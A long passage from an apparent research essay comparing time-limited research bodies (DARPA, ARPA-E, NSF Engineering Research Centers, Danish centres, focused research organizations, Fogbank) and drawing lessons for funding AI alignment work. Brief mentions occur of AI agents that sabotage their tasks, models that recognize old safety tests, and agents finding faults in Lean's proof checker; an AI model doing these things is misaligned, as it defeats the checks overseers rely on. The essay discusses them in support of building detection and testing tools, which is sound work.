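ARPA-E also shows that an agency meant to outlast its programmes may not survive. President Trump has repeatedly tried to eliminate it or cut its funding. The Business Download reported that a list of cancelled energy awards leaked in October 2025 included five from ARPA-E worth $46.26 million. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, argues that continuing doubt about the agency's future will undermine its success even if its budget survives. The NIH delays caused harm in much the same way, through uncertainty.

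### Famous successes and missing failures

People recommend the DARPA model because of the internet and stealth technology, but those successes are a very poor sample of the model's results. Hardly anybody cites the agency Congress created for homeland security in 2002, which copied DARPA and had a similar name and design. Elliott recalls that it collapsed after a short time, and that people who had worked there blamed its lack of a clear mission.

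DARPA differs from other research funders in many ways, including its large budget, its unusual freedom in hiring and contracting, and a customer with a great deal of money to spend. No one has compared it with an otherwise similar agency whose managers stay for 20 years, so nobody knows how much of its success comes from its managers' short terms.

Some of the most successful defence programmes had leaders who served much longer. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than 30 years, until 1982. The first nuclear submarine got under way in 1955, and Rickover stayed to oversee the reactors, their suppliers and the training of their crews. After he left, the government gave the director an eight-year term, about twice as long as a DARPA manager's. Rickover is a famous success too, and people who spend 30 years running something mediocre don't become famous.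 But his example shows that ambitious engineering doesn't require short terms, and it suggests that long terms help when somebody has to answer for a system every year it runs, as with a reactor.

DARPA survived partly by handing continuing duties to permanent organizations, which left it free to start other work. According to *The DARPA Model*, about half its staff left when its space programmes moved to NASA soon after DARPA was founded, and it later had to hand missile defence to the Army over the objections of some of its managers.

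### What an alignment funder could copy

DARPA's record supports programmes that expire inside a lasting institution. It gives much less support to founding a laboratory that closes after five years, because DARPA's contractors mostly don't close. When a programme ends, a professor goes back to other grants and an engineer at IBM moves to another project. An alignment nonprofit that gets all its money from one programme would have to dismiss everyone. A funder who wants DARPA's freedom to end programmes therefore needs to place its teams in universities or institutes that can keep them, or pay for a host that can.

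The funder would also need a user for the results. DARPA has the armed forces, and even they often refuse its work. The likely users of alignment research are AI companies and government bodies such as UK AISI. Before a programme starts, a funder could ask one of them to test a method or maintain a dataset. A promise to look at the results "when they are ready" wouldn't have helped the diamond programme much.

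Some of DARPA's problems could be fixed without much money. The Potomac Institute recommended matching a manager's term to the length of the programme. For a four-year programme, a six-year term would leave a year to design it and a year to hand it over. The funder could also provide a way to keep results available after a programme ends, which DARPA lacked. If it held back $2 million of a $20 million programme, it could pay four people $250,000 a year each for two years to answer questions, fix code and look for users.

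ARPA-E's milestones are harder to copy. Its staff can measure whether a battery holds its charge, but alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress. A manager who must decide every six months may reward whatever is easiest to measure, and so steer researchers toward it. Early termination suits tools, datasets and experiments with clear outcomes. Uncertain theoretical work would do better with a fixed term that nobody can shorten. Researchers also need to know which arrangement applies before they leave another job, particularly since ARIA, a British agency run on similar lines, has cancelled a competition in this field.

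Testing each new AI model for dangerous behaviour is more like Rickover's work on naval reactors than a DARPA programme. A four-year programme could invent a better test, but a permanent organization should run it afterwards.

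## Follow-up studies of research centres with fixed-term funding

A university centre built around one large grant has more to lose when its funding ends than DARPA contractors, who mostly return to other work after a programme. The United States and Denmark have founded dozens of these centres, and researchers have studied what happened to them after the main grant ended. In nearly all cases the end date was known from the start, so the centres are probably the largest sample of research groups with a known end to their main funding. In both countries, though, only the grant expired, and the centres were free to continue if they found other funding.

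### How many American centres survived

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding Engineering Research Centers in 1985. Each brings together several university departments and a group of companies to develop a technology, such as optical computing, and to train students in it. NSF provides roughly a third to a half of a centre's money for ten years (eleven for the early centres), reduces its grant over the last two years, and then stops. A centre can apply again only with a substantially different plan. The White House budget office asked for this limit in 1986, after the first centres had opened.

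NSF calls the end of its funding "graduation" and expects the centres to support themselves afterwards. For *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (2010), Williams and Lewis sent a questionnaire to the directors of all the graduated centres to find out how many did. Twenty-six replied, and fourteen of them also completed a longer questionnaire. Williams and Lewis followed up with interviews and emails.

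The right figure for graduated centres is 33. Williams and Lewis list them by name, including three earthquake engineering centres paid for with other NSF funds. The ERC Association's advice to centre directors cites Williams and Lewis but gives the number as 31.

Of those 33, 27 (82%) were still operating in January 2010. One of the other six had merged into a successor at the same university, so only five had disbanded. However, two of the 27 had shrunk to one or two faculty members.

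The 82% survival rate overstates how well the centres lasted without NSF money, because many had only recently lost it. Of the 14 centres whose NSF funding had ended by 2000, only eight (57%) were still running in 2010. All 19 that lost it later were still running, but some had been without it for only two years. Williams and Lewis suggest that the later centres may have planned better, or that universities had not yet had time to lose interest in them. A follow-up ten years later could distinguish between these explanations, but there doesn't seem to have been one.

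### What the survivors gave up

Most centres became smaller. The effect looks milder if the disbanded centres are left out:

| Directors reporting a fall in | All centres that replied | Surviving centres only |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | More than 80% | More than 70% |
| Faculty involved | 62% | 47% |
| Graduate students | 57% | 40% |
| Undergraduates | 70% | 57% |

Surviving centres averaged about $6 million a year, but one very large centre raised the average, and the median was about $2 million. Centres that still had NSF support in 2009 averaged $7.6 million from all sources. Most of the graduated centres also had fewer company sponsors. NSF's name had helped attract sponsors, and some companies wondered why NSF would abandon good research.

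The cuts were uneven because NSF's money had been the most flexible. Centres had used it for things nobody else wanted to pay for, including long-term research, undergraduates, technicians and equipment. Two-thirds of the centres planned to drop outreach to schools and similar programmes when they graduated from NSF funding. Sixty per cent eliminated the post of education director, and half stopped special efforts to recruit women and minorities.

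Directors spent more time looking for money and less on research. Most also reported more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely on industry. In their experience, companies valued fundamental research but were generally unwilling to pay for it. Yet only a few directors said their own centre did less fundamental research across disciplines than before. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller budgets, and directors had an obvious reason to describe their centres as unchanged.

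Williams and Lewis judged that 23 of the 27 survivors, or 70% of the original 33 centres, had kept the features that define an Engineering Research Center, such as combining research, teaching and work with industry. A centre could meet this definition while working on something quite different.

### What predicted survival

Williams and Lewis compared the ten centres that seemed most successful with the eight that seemed to have struggled most. Eight of the ten successful centres had planned to continue as the same kind of centre, as had three of the eight struggling ones. The successful centres mostly built on what they were already good at, while the struggling centres made large changes to their mission, staff and programmes.

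This could mean that chasing new money in unfamiliar fields is a bad strategy, or equally that strong centres did not need to change while weak ones had to take whatever work they could find. The successful centres also tended to have a committed core of faculty, a supportive university and a field that was still developing, and they had involved staff and sponsors in their planning. Williams and Lewis warn that these are judgements made with hindsight and that they had less information about the centres that did badly.

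Some early centres hoped for a second NSF grant. Nine applied and three succeeded, all three from the first group. Williams and Lewis suspect that applying distracted centres from finding other support, since all the centres that later disbanded came from the years when applying again was popular. But most of the centres founded in 1986 had also pursued a second grant, and all five that graduated were still running in 2010. Centres probably wasted some time seeking renewal, but that doesn't explain well which ones closed.

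The ERC Association recommends asking for permanent funding in years four to six, while the university and sponsors are still excited. This is good advice for a centre that wants to survive, but it means directors start campaigning about halfway through a ten-year grant. An organization with five years of funding would have to start in its second or third year, when it might have no results to show.

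### Denmark's ten-year centres

Denmark's centres are a useful comparison because they do basic research and have much less need to please industry. Parliament created the Danish National Research Foundation in 1991, and its early centres studied subjects as different as muscles, quantum optics and the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. By law, the foundation supports a centre only for a set number of years. The limit is usually ten, with a review around the middle. A centre's leader can apply for another grant, but only for an entirely new idea, and rarely gets one.

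The Danish National Research Foundation's *DNRF Self-assessment* (2025) reports that only two of the 50 centres opened between 2006 and 2018 lost their funding because of a poor mid-term review. Another four ended during their first period, apparently because their leaders left. In 2013 an international panel worried that so few closures showed an unwillingness to take risks. The foundation's board replies that centres are good at changing course when a project fails, and that a greater threat of closure might make them more cautious in their early years.

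Danish reviewers, like those in Texas, therefore renewed nearly everything. But the ten-year limit applied even to centres the foundation admired. People from the quantum optics centre complained that even successful centres could not be extended. If a funder wants its support to end, a fixed limit is much more dependable than a review.

The foundation's own end date is less firm. Its current capital is supposed to last until the end of 2036, but the government has already topped it up twice, with 3 billion kroner in 2008 and another 3 billion in 2015. Its staff could reasonably hope for a third payment.

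### What remained after twenty years

The foundation asked researchers at Aarhus University to study its earliest centres. Alnor, Schneider and Degn (2023) report the results in *Centers of Excellence from the Danish National Research Foundation 1993-2005*. They sent a survey to 60 former centre directors, including some from a slightly later group, and 32 replied. They also interviewed 28 people connected with nine of the centres and updated an earlier analysis of how often other researchers cited the centres' papers.

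Nearly all the directors said their centre's research still received academic attention, and about three-quarters thought it had significantly changed their discipline. Two-thirds had little or no difficulty getting money to continue the work, while a quarter found it difficult.

The nine centres fared very differently after their funding ended. The Kierkegaard centre won state funding and was still active in 2023. The centre for biological sequence analysis kept running after its grant and helped create a university department. The computer science centre continues within its host department and led to other centres in the same field. At least one centre shut down almost immediately, and its people dispersed. Even where the work continued, most interviewees remembered the transition as difficult. It was easier for centres that had kept applying for other grants.

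Data and reputation also needed maintenance. People from the labour market centre pointed out that datasets are expensive to maintain once a grant runs out. Someone from the Kierkegaard centre said that "legacy requires maintenance", although its main product, a 28-volume edition of Kierkegaard's writings with 27 volumes of commentary, needs less than most. Unlike a database or a piece of software, a printed edition will still be usable after everybody who worked on it has left.

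Many interviewees thought that the centres' most important legacy was their young researchers. Some from the muscle centre later led their own groups and centres, and some from the labour market centre joined Denmark's Economic Council. But these are the people former colleagues remember, and no one has traced the rest. The Danish National Research Foundation's *Lasting Value from DNRF Centers of Excellence* (2023) also describes talent as the early centres' most important long-term contribution, but acknowledges that the Aarhus study provides only limited evidence about it.

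The citation analysis covered 57 centres, many of them more recent. Almost half had at least 20% of their papers among the most-cited 10% worldwide, twice the expected share. Nine centres fell below the expected share, including one run by the chemist Morten Meldal, which had only 8%. One of that centre's papers became a founding work of "click chemistry", a way of joining molecules, for which Meldal shared the 2022 Nobel Prize. A funder who judged centres by their average paper would have ranked Meldal's near the bottom.

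Twenty-three of the 25 directors who named the most important features of their grants mentioned length. About three-quarters thought the grant had let them take more risks than other funding would have. But more of them disagreed than agreed that their own research had been unusually uncertain for its field. Ten years of funding may let people take risks, as Manso's model predicts, without leading most of them to do so.

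Directors were recalling events from up to thirty years ago, and people whose centres went well may have been more willing to talk. Alnor and colleagues had no comparison group, and say a suitable one would be very hard to construct. The foundation had chosen outstanding researchers, who would probably have done influential work with ordinary grants. No one counted how many of the early centres still existed, so there is no Danish equivalent of the American 82%. The foundation admits in *Do Centers of Excellence create lasting value for posterity?* (2023) that it normally follows centres only while they are active.

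A newer evaluation, which the Danish research ministry commissioned from the consultancy Iris Group, was also favourable. According to the Danish National Research Foundation's *The DNRF Annual Report* (2026), it concluded that the centres still enable excellent research. It also recommended that the foundation keep its activities at least at their current level (Danish National Research Foundation, 2025). These conclusions concern what centres achieve with the money and provide little evidence of what happens when it stops.

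### Value, inertia or drift

Williams and Lewis treat a centre's survival as success. Survival is some evidence of value, because universities, companies and government agencies chose to keep paying when they had other uses for their money. But staff want their centre to continue whether or not it is still useful, and a centre that changes its work often enough can always find something to do.

The centre for advanced electronic materials at North Carolina State University shows why closure is a poor measure of failure. It opened in 1988 to develop a way to process silicon wafers one at a time. By the time its NSF grant ended in 1999, the semiconductor industry had adopted most such techniques. The researchers continued related work until 2004, but by then companies were losing interest in silicon. The group failed to win a large grant for molecular devices and disbanded. The laboratories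 became shared facilities, the extra faculty posts survived, and the researchers continued working with their own grants.

Williams and Lewis had to count this centre among the six that didn't survive, though it had largely finished its task, left useful things behind and put almost no senior staff out of work. That is about as good an ending as a time-limited organization could hope for. If the centre had won the molecular devices grant, they would have counted it as a success, even though it would have been doing something quite different from what it was founded to do.

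Mississippi State University's centre opened in 1990 to make computer simulation quicker and cheaper for engineers. After its NSF grant ended, it found new funders, its budget grew from about $17 million to almost $50 million, and the number of people involved nearly doubled, to 486. It became a confederation of five centres, whose work extended to farming and to supporting users of the defence department's supercomputers. Its leaders concluded that they could not keep NSF's balance of research, education and outreach when each new funder was paying for something specific. They made that decision openly, so it isn't mission drift in the strict sense, but the change in funders led them to it.

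The evidence for drift across the American centres is suggestive. Most directors reported more short-term work, and more than 80% of the survivors had started new research programmes. An earlier study by the research institute SRI unexpectedly found that strong industry support could make it harder for a centre to keep its original character. However, nearly three-quarters of the survivors said that their field or industry had changed, so some of the new programmes were probably sensible. Nobody has sorted the centres' projects year by year to tell drift from adaptation.

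The end of a grant probably does little to prevent drift if the organization is free to look for another one, and it may well cause some. NSF had funded work that other funders wouldn't support, and that work was most at risk when the NSF money stopped. An alignment group would face a similar choice if its philanthropic grant ended and an AI company offered to replace it. The company might pay for tests of its next model, but the American record gives little reason to expect it to pay for ten years of theory.

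### The role of the host

The centres had the advantage of a host university, which an independent nonprofit lacks. In Denmark the host normally pays the salaries of tenured staff throughout the grant, so they still have jobs when it ends. Other staff don't have this protection. According to the Danish National Research Foundation, an average centre had the equivalent of about 31 full-time staff between 2012 and 2023. Only six were faculty, while almost 19 were PhD students, postdocs or assistant professors, most of them in temporary posts that would have ended anyway.

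An alignment nonprofit with 31 staff might have no tenured professors and few PhD students. If it closed, the senior researchers would lose their jobs too, and no department would remain to keep the equipment or answer questions about the data. It would also have no university to lend it money while it looked for new funders. The American host universities typically gave graduated centres between $50,000 and $1 million a year in cash or other support, such as laboratory space. An independent organization that lost its main grant would therefore probably have a lower chance of surviving than the older American centres, 57% of which were still running in 2010.

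Host universities can also be unreliable. The University of Colorado's centre for optical computing planned to fund itself with royalties from its inventions after its NSF grant ended in 1998, and the university agreed. For a few years the royalties came to about $30,000 a year and nobody objected. When they passed $1 million in 2005, the dean of engineering cancelled the agreement and took the money for the college, and the centre eventually disbanded. The University of Maryland's centre did better and won its own line in the state budget, but it often took more than its share of the university's cuts, and it describes reminding the university of its worth as "a never-ending task".

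Some of the Danish centres had the opposite problem. Their members worked so closely together, in their own premises, that the centres became "islands" and found it hard to rejoin the departments around them. The labour market centre, which was physically separate from other research groups, had this difficulty even though its young researchers found the atmosphere stimulating. Working closely together makes a team productive, but it can also leave the team without supporters in the host institution when it needs them.

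An alignment organization inside a university should settle these questions before it opens, while the university still wants the grant. A contract could specify which staff the university will employ afterwards, who will own the data and computing equipment, and who will receive any income. It should also cover what happens if the income is large, since Colorado's agreement held only while the amount was small.

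An independent organization has to arrange similar support itself or plan to close. If its founders would rather close than take whatever work the next funder wants, they need to write that into the charter, because the end of a grant won't by itself ensure that the organization closes. They could then reduce funding over two years, as NSF does, which gives staff more warning than the sudden gaps that harmed junior scientists at the NIH. The organization could spend those years handing over its work instead of looking for a new sponsor.

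## Case reports from focused research organizations

Founders of a focused research organization (FRO) are expected to plan its ending before they open it. The model is so new that public accounts of an FRO closing on schedule are hard to find.

### The design

The idea for focused research organizations (FROs) came from researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT who were mostly mapping the brain. Some research tools take too much engineering for a university group, and companies have little reason to build them and share them widely. The researchers designed FROs to do this work.

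Marblestone and Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to launch FROs. They look for projects that need 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years. One FRO, E11 Bio, is trying to make it a hundred times cheaper to map a brain's wiring. Each team has to plan whether its results will go to a permanent foundation, a public body, a company or something in between.

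Rodriques and Marblestone argue that a time limit prevents mission creep and ageing. A team with a five-year limit has little reason to look for a second purpose, and it is likely to close before its early habits become fixed rules. But this works only if the team closes on schedule, and the first FROs are only now old enough for anyone to check whether they do.

Convergent Research has no published end date. It has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, and its FROs are its subsidiaries. It sits on their boards, deals with their funders and does some of their human resources work. An FRO therefore resembles a DARPA programme, a temporary project inside a longer-lived institution, except that an FRO's staff work for the project.

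### What the founders learned in four years

In autumn 2025, Marblestone, Gamick and two colleagues published their lessons from focused research organizations (FROs). They had little trouble recruiting. Their recruits have included chairs of academic departments, and Nobel laureates have asked whether an FRO would suit their projects.

Many early proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing exact numerical milestones into contracts, but teams could not predict years ahead which milestones would still make sense. Convergent now wants each team to keep one long-term aim and revise its near-term goals several times a year. Teams also set go/no-go points, where a bad result can justify abandoning the project early.

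Flexible goals are probably better for the research, but they make mission drift harder to detect. If the goals change every few months, an outsider can judge a team only against its long-term aim, which therefore has to be narrow.

Fundraising was hardest when a fast-moving project needed more money midway. Convergent therefore tries to secure as much of the budget as possible before launch. It would also like to start some projects with just enough money to tackle the first technical challenges and find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical. These aims conflict. A small first stage saves money on ideas that can't work, but a team that has to win most of its funding after a year will be tempted to choose safe work that year, as Manso's model predicts. The small stage makes most sense when it answers a specific technical question and a negative answer doesn't count against the people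 who found it.

The last lesson was that a working prototype doesn't spread by itself, so a team has to find users while it still has staff to help them. Each FRO now recruits a committee of experts to make introductions. [C]Worthy, which builds models for measuring carbon removal, got an established climate data nonprofit to help package and distribute them.

Marblestone and Gamick name the FROs behind several successes but not the ones whose founders struggled to make quick decisions or manage a growing team. They acknowledge missed goals and overspending but give no figures. Those two admissions are more believable than their general optimism, because the two authors need funders to like their model and the admissions don't help them raise money.

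### Lean: a project that became infrastructure

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean's focused research organization (FRO) is the best documented FRO, but much of what made Lean famous predates the organization.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. According to the Lean FRO's own history, Lean's users started Mathlib, its large library of mathematics, in 2017, and work on the current version, Lean 4, began in 2018. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the FRO in July 2023, the same month that the community finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4. The official release of Lean 4 followed two months later, so most of the work on it was done in the five years before the FRO was founded.

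The FRO contributed sustained engineering. De Moura's *The State of Lean*, a talk from January 2026, lists twelve releases in one year, along with a new compiler, a new tool that fills in parts of proofs automatically, and autocomplete that runs 3.5 times faster. The Lean FRO reports that monthly users rose by 49% and the number of courses by 89% in its first year. Interest in AI and mathematics was growing anyway, so some of those users would have come without the FRO. The team had also planned to track how much extra work a formal proof takes, but could not calculate the figure reliably.

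The Lean FRO promised a code formatter and a more efficient way for compiled programs to use memory by July 2026, but both are still unfinished in its plan for September 2026 to February 2027. The team expects to start building the memory feature only in early 2027, and has also stopped making yearly plans because its field changes too quickly.

At its launch, the Lean FRO (2023) gave itself a five-year mission, ending in July 2028, to make Lean self-sustaining. A year later, it said it wanted to become a foundation like those behind the open-source projects Rust and Linux, so it planned to convert rather than disband. Its current roadmap ends 17 months before the mission does and includes no steps towards either a foundation or a closure.

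The Lean FRO's funding has grown. The financier Alex Gerko gave it $5 million in 2025, and in July 2026 Amazon made the largest donation in the FRO's history, which Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization* describes as long-term support. Amazon uses Lean to verify its own software. It wants Lean to stay outside the company because customers and regulators find it easier to trust a proof when they can inspect the tools behind it. The separation is incomplete, since de Moura, the FRO's chief architect, also works for its largest donor, Amazon.

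Closing has become harder as more people rely on Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers contained a sign error, and none of those three had been checked in Lean. The same post warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before trusting it.

The checker also needs more protection than it did in 2023, because AI agents are very good at finding faults in it. A fault in the core of a proof checker could make it accept a false theorem. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that, in response to two rounds of such faults in August, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so users can test a proof with several independent programs. Claude wrote one of these checkers and proved it consistent, under close human supervision.

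The FRO began as a project with a finite budget, but its success created work that has to continue permanently. If the FRO disbanded in 2028, somebody would have to take over this work almost at once. Its position is similar to that of the Texas Medical Board, whose end date nobody expected to take effect.

The organization has also expanded its scope despite its time limit. Its founding aims were to let Lean handle larger projects, make it easier to use and automate more of each proof. It now also runs a library of mathematics written by AI agents, a set of verified algebra programs and a public registry of checked results. The team explained these additions in its roadmap, so they are an open change of plan rather than mission drift. Users keep asking for a debugger, but the team refuses to build one now because AI agents already find bugs well.

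The public purpose has survived so far, and it would partly survive if the organization closed, because anyone can copy Lean's code. The small group of engineers who understand the compiler and the checker would be harder to replace.

### Forest Neurotech: a nonprofit with a company beside it

Forest Neurotech started in 2023 to build an ultrasound device that can sense and influence activity across the whole brain without penetrating it. Its donors included Eric Schmidt and Kenneth Griffin's philanthropic organization. In its announcement on Business Wire, Forest said it hoped researchers would use the device to develop treatments for conditions such as seizures and severe depression. Forest saved months of work by using ultrasound chips from another company, Butterfly Network.

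By early 2026 the device was in an early safety trial in the UK, and a company called Merge Labs had spun out of Forest. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was joining the company's first funding round. The round raised $252 million, according to Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*. That is nearly two-thirds of what Convergent had secured for all its FROs. Merge's co-founders include Forest's chief executive, Sumner Norman, and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

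Forest has not closed. It plans to continue as a nonprofit and collaborate with Merge, according to *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman's New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*. It doesn't seem to have published an end date, though Convergent's usual limits would put one between 2026 and 2030.

In some ways this is how the FRO model is meant to work. Donors paid for the early, risky years, and investors then put in far more than the donors could. The spin-out may also keep people together, as happened with inventors who moved jointly from bankrupt firms.

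It is less clear that Forest's public purpose carried over to Merge along with the money. Forest had medical and research aims, while Merge wants to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence" and had not said at its launch which applications it would pursue. The public statements also do not specify how the two organizations will divide patents and staff time, which will determine whether outside researchers get an affordable tool or have to wait for a product.

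An alignment FRO could face the same pressure. Suppose its team builds the best available software for catching AI agents that sabotage their tasks. An AI company could offer the team ten times its budget to continue the work in-house. The staff would stay in alignment, so talent continuity would be excellent, but rival laboratories and government testers might lose access to the software. The founders could protect that access by releasing each version under an open licence as they finish it, before anyone makes an offer. They should also decide early whether the chief executive may hold a post at a company that wants the technology.

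### No public failures

Nobody seems to have published an account of an FRO that closed early or missed its aim. The nearest candidate is Rejuvenome, which set out to test anti-ageing treatments in mice. The biographical page *Adam Marblestone* lists it among the early FROs, but it is not among the seven running projects listed in Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner*.

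The omission proves very little, since Rejuvenome may have been run by another organization, moved, or changed its name. Without a public explanation, we can't tell whether it reached its planned end, what it produced, or where its staff and data went.

The lack of failures is odd for an approach that is supposed to take risks. If each of the ten American FROs had a 20% chance of closing early, the chance that none of them would is about 11%. Several are young enough to fail later, and some may already have failed without announcing it. Convergent could easily clear this up by keeping a public list of every FRO it has launched, with the original end date and the reason for any change. Until it does, founders who study FROs to learn how to start a time-limited organization will find very little about how to close one.

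### Tech Labs and the British residency

The US government has begun to copy the model. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs. In December 2025 NSF announced Tech Labs, a programme to fund full-time teams in independent research organizations, with money tied to milestones. In a Federation of American Scientists article on such laboratories, Marblestone argues that interest in FROs has encouraged scientists to plan larger and more systematic projects.

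No Tech Lab has existed long enough for anyone to know how one ends. The programme relies on milestones, which is a concern given what Convergent learned about setting them years ahead. NSF could reduce the problem by letting teams revise their intermediate goals and tying funding only to a few decisions about whether to continue.

The British version has come closer to AI safety. In 2025 Convergent and ARIA invited proposals in several fields, including mathematics for safe AI. They received nearly 100 applications and chose five teams for a six-month residency. Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* lists the topics the teams were to present in December 2025. One was "Hardware for trustworthy AI", and the others concerned corals, brain mapping, ecological forecasting and environmental data.

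Two FROs launched in April 2026. Meridial is building a microscope system to track connections in living brains, and Echo Labs is building tools to monitor and forecast the condition of ecosystems. The AI hardware team was not one of the two, and it doesn't appear to have launched since. The reason isn't public, but it could have been the quality of the plan, a lack of money or a decision to pursue the work elsewhere.

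The two successful teams may soon face Convergent's fundraising problem. Convergent Research (2026) describes ARIA's awards, £14 million for Meridial and £7 million for Echo Labs, as initial funding. Echo Labs's award is less than half of $20 million, the low end of Convergent's usual range. Unless its work is unusually cheap, Echo Labs will have to raise more money while its staff are trying to build something.

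AI hardware suits an FRO, even though this team didn't launch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes secure devices that would check how AI chips are used, for example by counting the calculations in a training run. It divides the remaining work into separate projects, including an enclosure that reveals tampering and a trustworthy processor to go inside it. Engineers could try to break into the finished enclosure, which is a much clearer test than most alignment research allows. But such a device would only support alignment work, because it restricts what people do with AI systems and doesn't make the systems pursue the right goals.

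### Which alignment tasks fit

Marblestone and Gamick are now considering FROs for "controlling AI systems". The best candidates would be tasks that have a recognizable end, users who want the result, and someone to maintain it.

| Task | Can a team finish it? | Who could take it over? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled dataset of AI agents breaking rules | Yes, at an agreed size | A university or public institute | Good |
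| Software for examining a model's internal workings | Yes, for a stable first version | An open-source foundation | Good, if someone pays for upkeep |
| A suite of tests for dangerous behaviour | Only the first version | A permanent testing body | Good for building it, poor for running it |
| A proof that a training method limits unsafe behaviour | Nobody knows in advance | Other theorists | Poor |
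| Audits of each new model | No | Another permanent auditor | Poor |

The test suite is the least straightforward of these. A team of 20 could design the tests, check that different testers get the same results and teach others to use them. But some models will recognize old tests, so a host such as UK AISI would need to agree at the start to write new ones after the FRO closes. If no host will agree, the founders should either start a permanent organization or build something that stays useful for longer.

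Tools can also be useful to alignment without being alignment projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is funding open-source software that would let large groups of AI agents produce mathematically verified work. A team can finish and release that kind of software, but people would still have to decide which properties an AI system should have before anyone trusts it.

An FRO is poorly suited to the theory itself, because nobody can honestly budget five years and $35 million for proving a theorem that may be false. A go/no-go point would help if an early calculation could rule out the whole approach, but a theorist who is stuck after two years may be close to an answer or far from one.

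The usual three to seven years may also be too long for an alignment tool. In December 2023, mathematicians began a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Anthropic announced a complete version less than three years later. A team that spends five years building a dataset by hand could find that AI agents can produce a better one in a month. The Lean FRO already has people write the specifications for its algebra programs while AI agents write the code and the proofs.

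This makes small, short projects more attractive and weakens the case for starting a new organization to do them. If two engineers with a large computing budget can build a tool in six months, an existing laboratory can host them, so nobody has to recruit 20 people and then find them new jobs. FROs would still make sense for work that software can't speed up as much, such as building secure hardware, collecting judgements from human experts, or getting rival companies to adopt the same test.

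## Case studies of lost know-how and of planned closure

Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads, is a well-documented example of an organization losing know-how it later needed. Outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas. The US government last made Fogbank in the 1980s, and when it decided in 2000 to restart production, hardly anyone who knew how to make it was still around.

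### Remaking Fogbank

The factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making Fogbank, a warhead material, when nobody expected to need more, and the government later dismantled the factory. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, then began refurbishing a submarine warhead that contained Fogbank, it lacked the knowledge to make more. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the weapons programme had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left.

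NNSA recognized the problem and made a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in a small surviving pilot plant, and develop a substitute in case those efforts failed. But the factory opened about a year late. NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons, and it shelved the substitute, partly because it was confident that the weapons programme, having made Fogbank before, could do so again. NNSA had already warned in its own review of an earlier warhead that such assumptions are often wrong.

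In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all in case production failed again, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby. Less than a third of the extra cost was for relearning how to make Fogbank.

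The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but their version produced a purer material than the original. The warheads needed one of the old impurities, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back. The records evidently didn't show that the impurity mattered. People can follow a successful procedure for years without knowing, and therefore without recording, which part of it matters.

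NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it called the difficulties normal for a complex new factory but conceded that retirements had made them worse. GAO mainly blamed management, because the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's delay. Both explanations are compatible with lost know-how. NNSA needed two years of practice because it had lost its experts, and bad management then used up one of those years. A successor to a closed laboratory could easily repeat the mistake, since time set aside for relearning looks like slack to anyone short of money.

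### Skills that were never in the files

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons, even if the physics textbooks survived.

The physicists who built the first bomb had expected the design to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the only real difficulty would be producing the plutonium. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that the first plan for the laboratory had room for about 40 people. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. They had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off detonators at almost the same instant.

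In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support but still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original.

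These delays don't measure tacit knowledge alone, because a country copying the bomb also had to produce the plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do so after being devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. The British experience is still a warning to anyone who plans to restore a closed laboratory by rehiring a few of its staff. Most recruits at Los Alamos had narrow tasks, so a handful of them could not have known how to do everything.

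By the late 1980s weapons designers had computer programs up to a million lines long. They told MacKenzie that the programs captured 95% of the relevant physics at best, and sometimes only half. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the actual explosion. Designers had to use their judgement for the rest, and no more than a few dozen Americans were fully experienced designers. Designers have an interest in saying that computers can't replace them, but the errors in the predictions support their claim.

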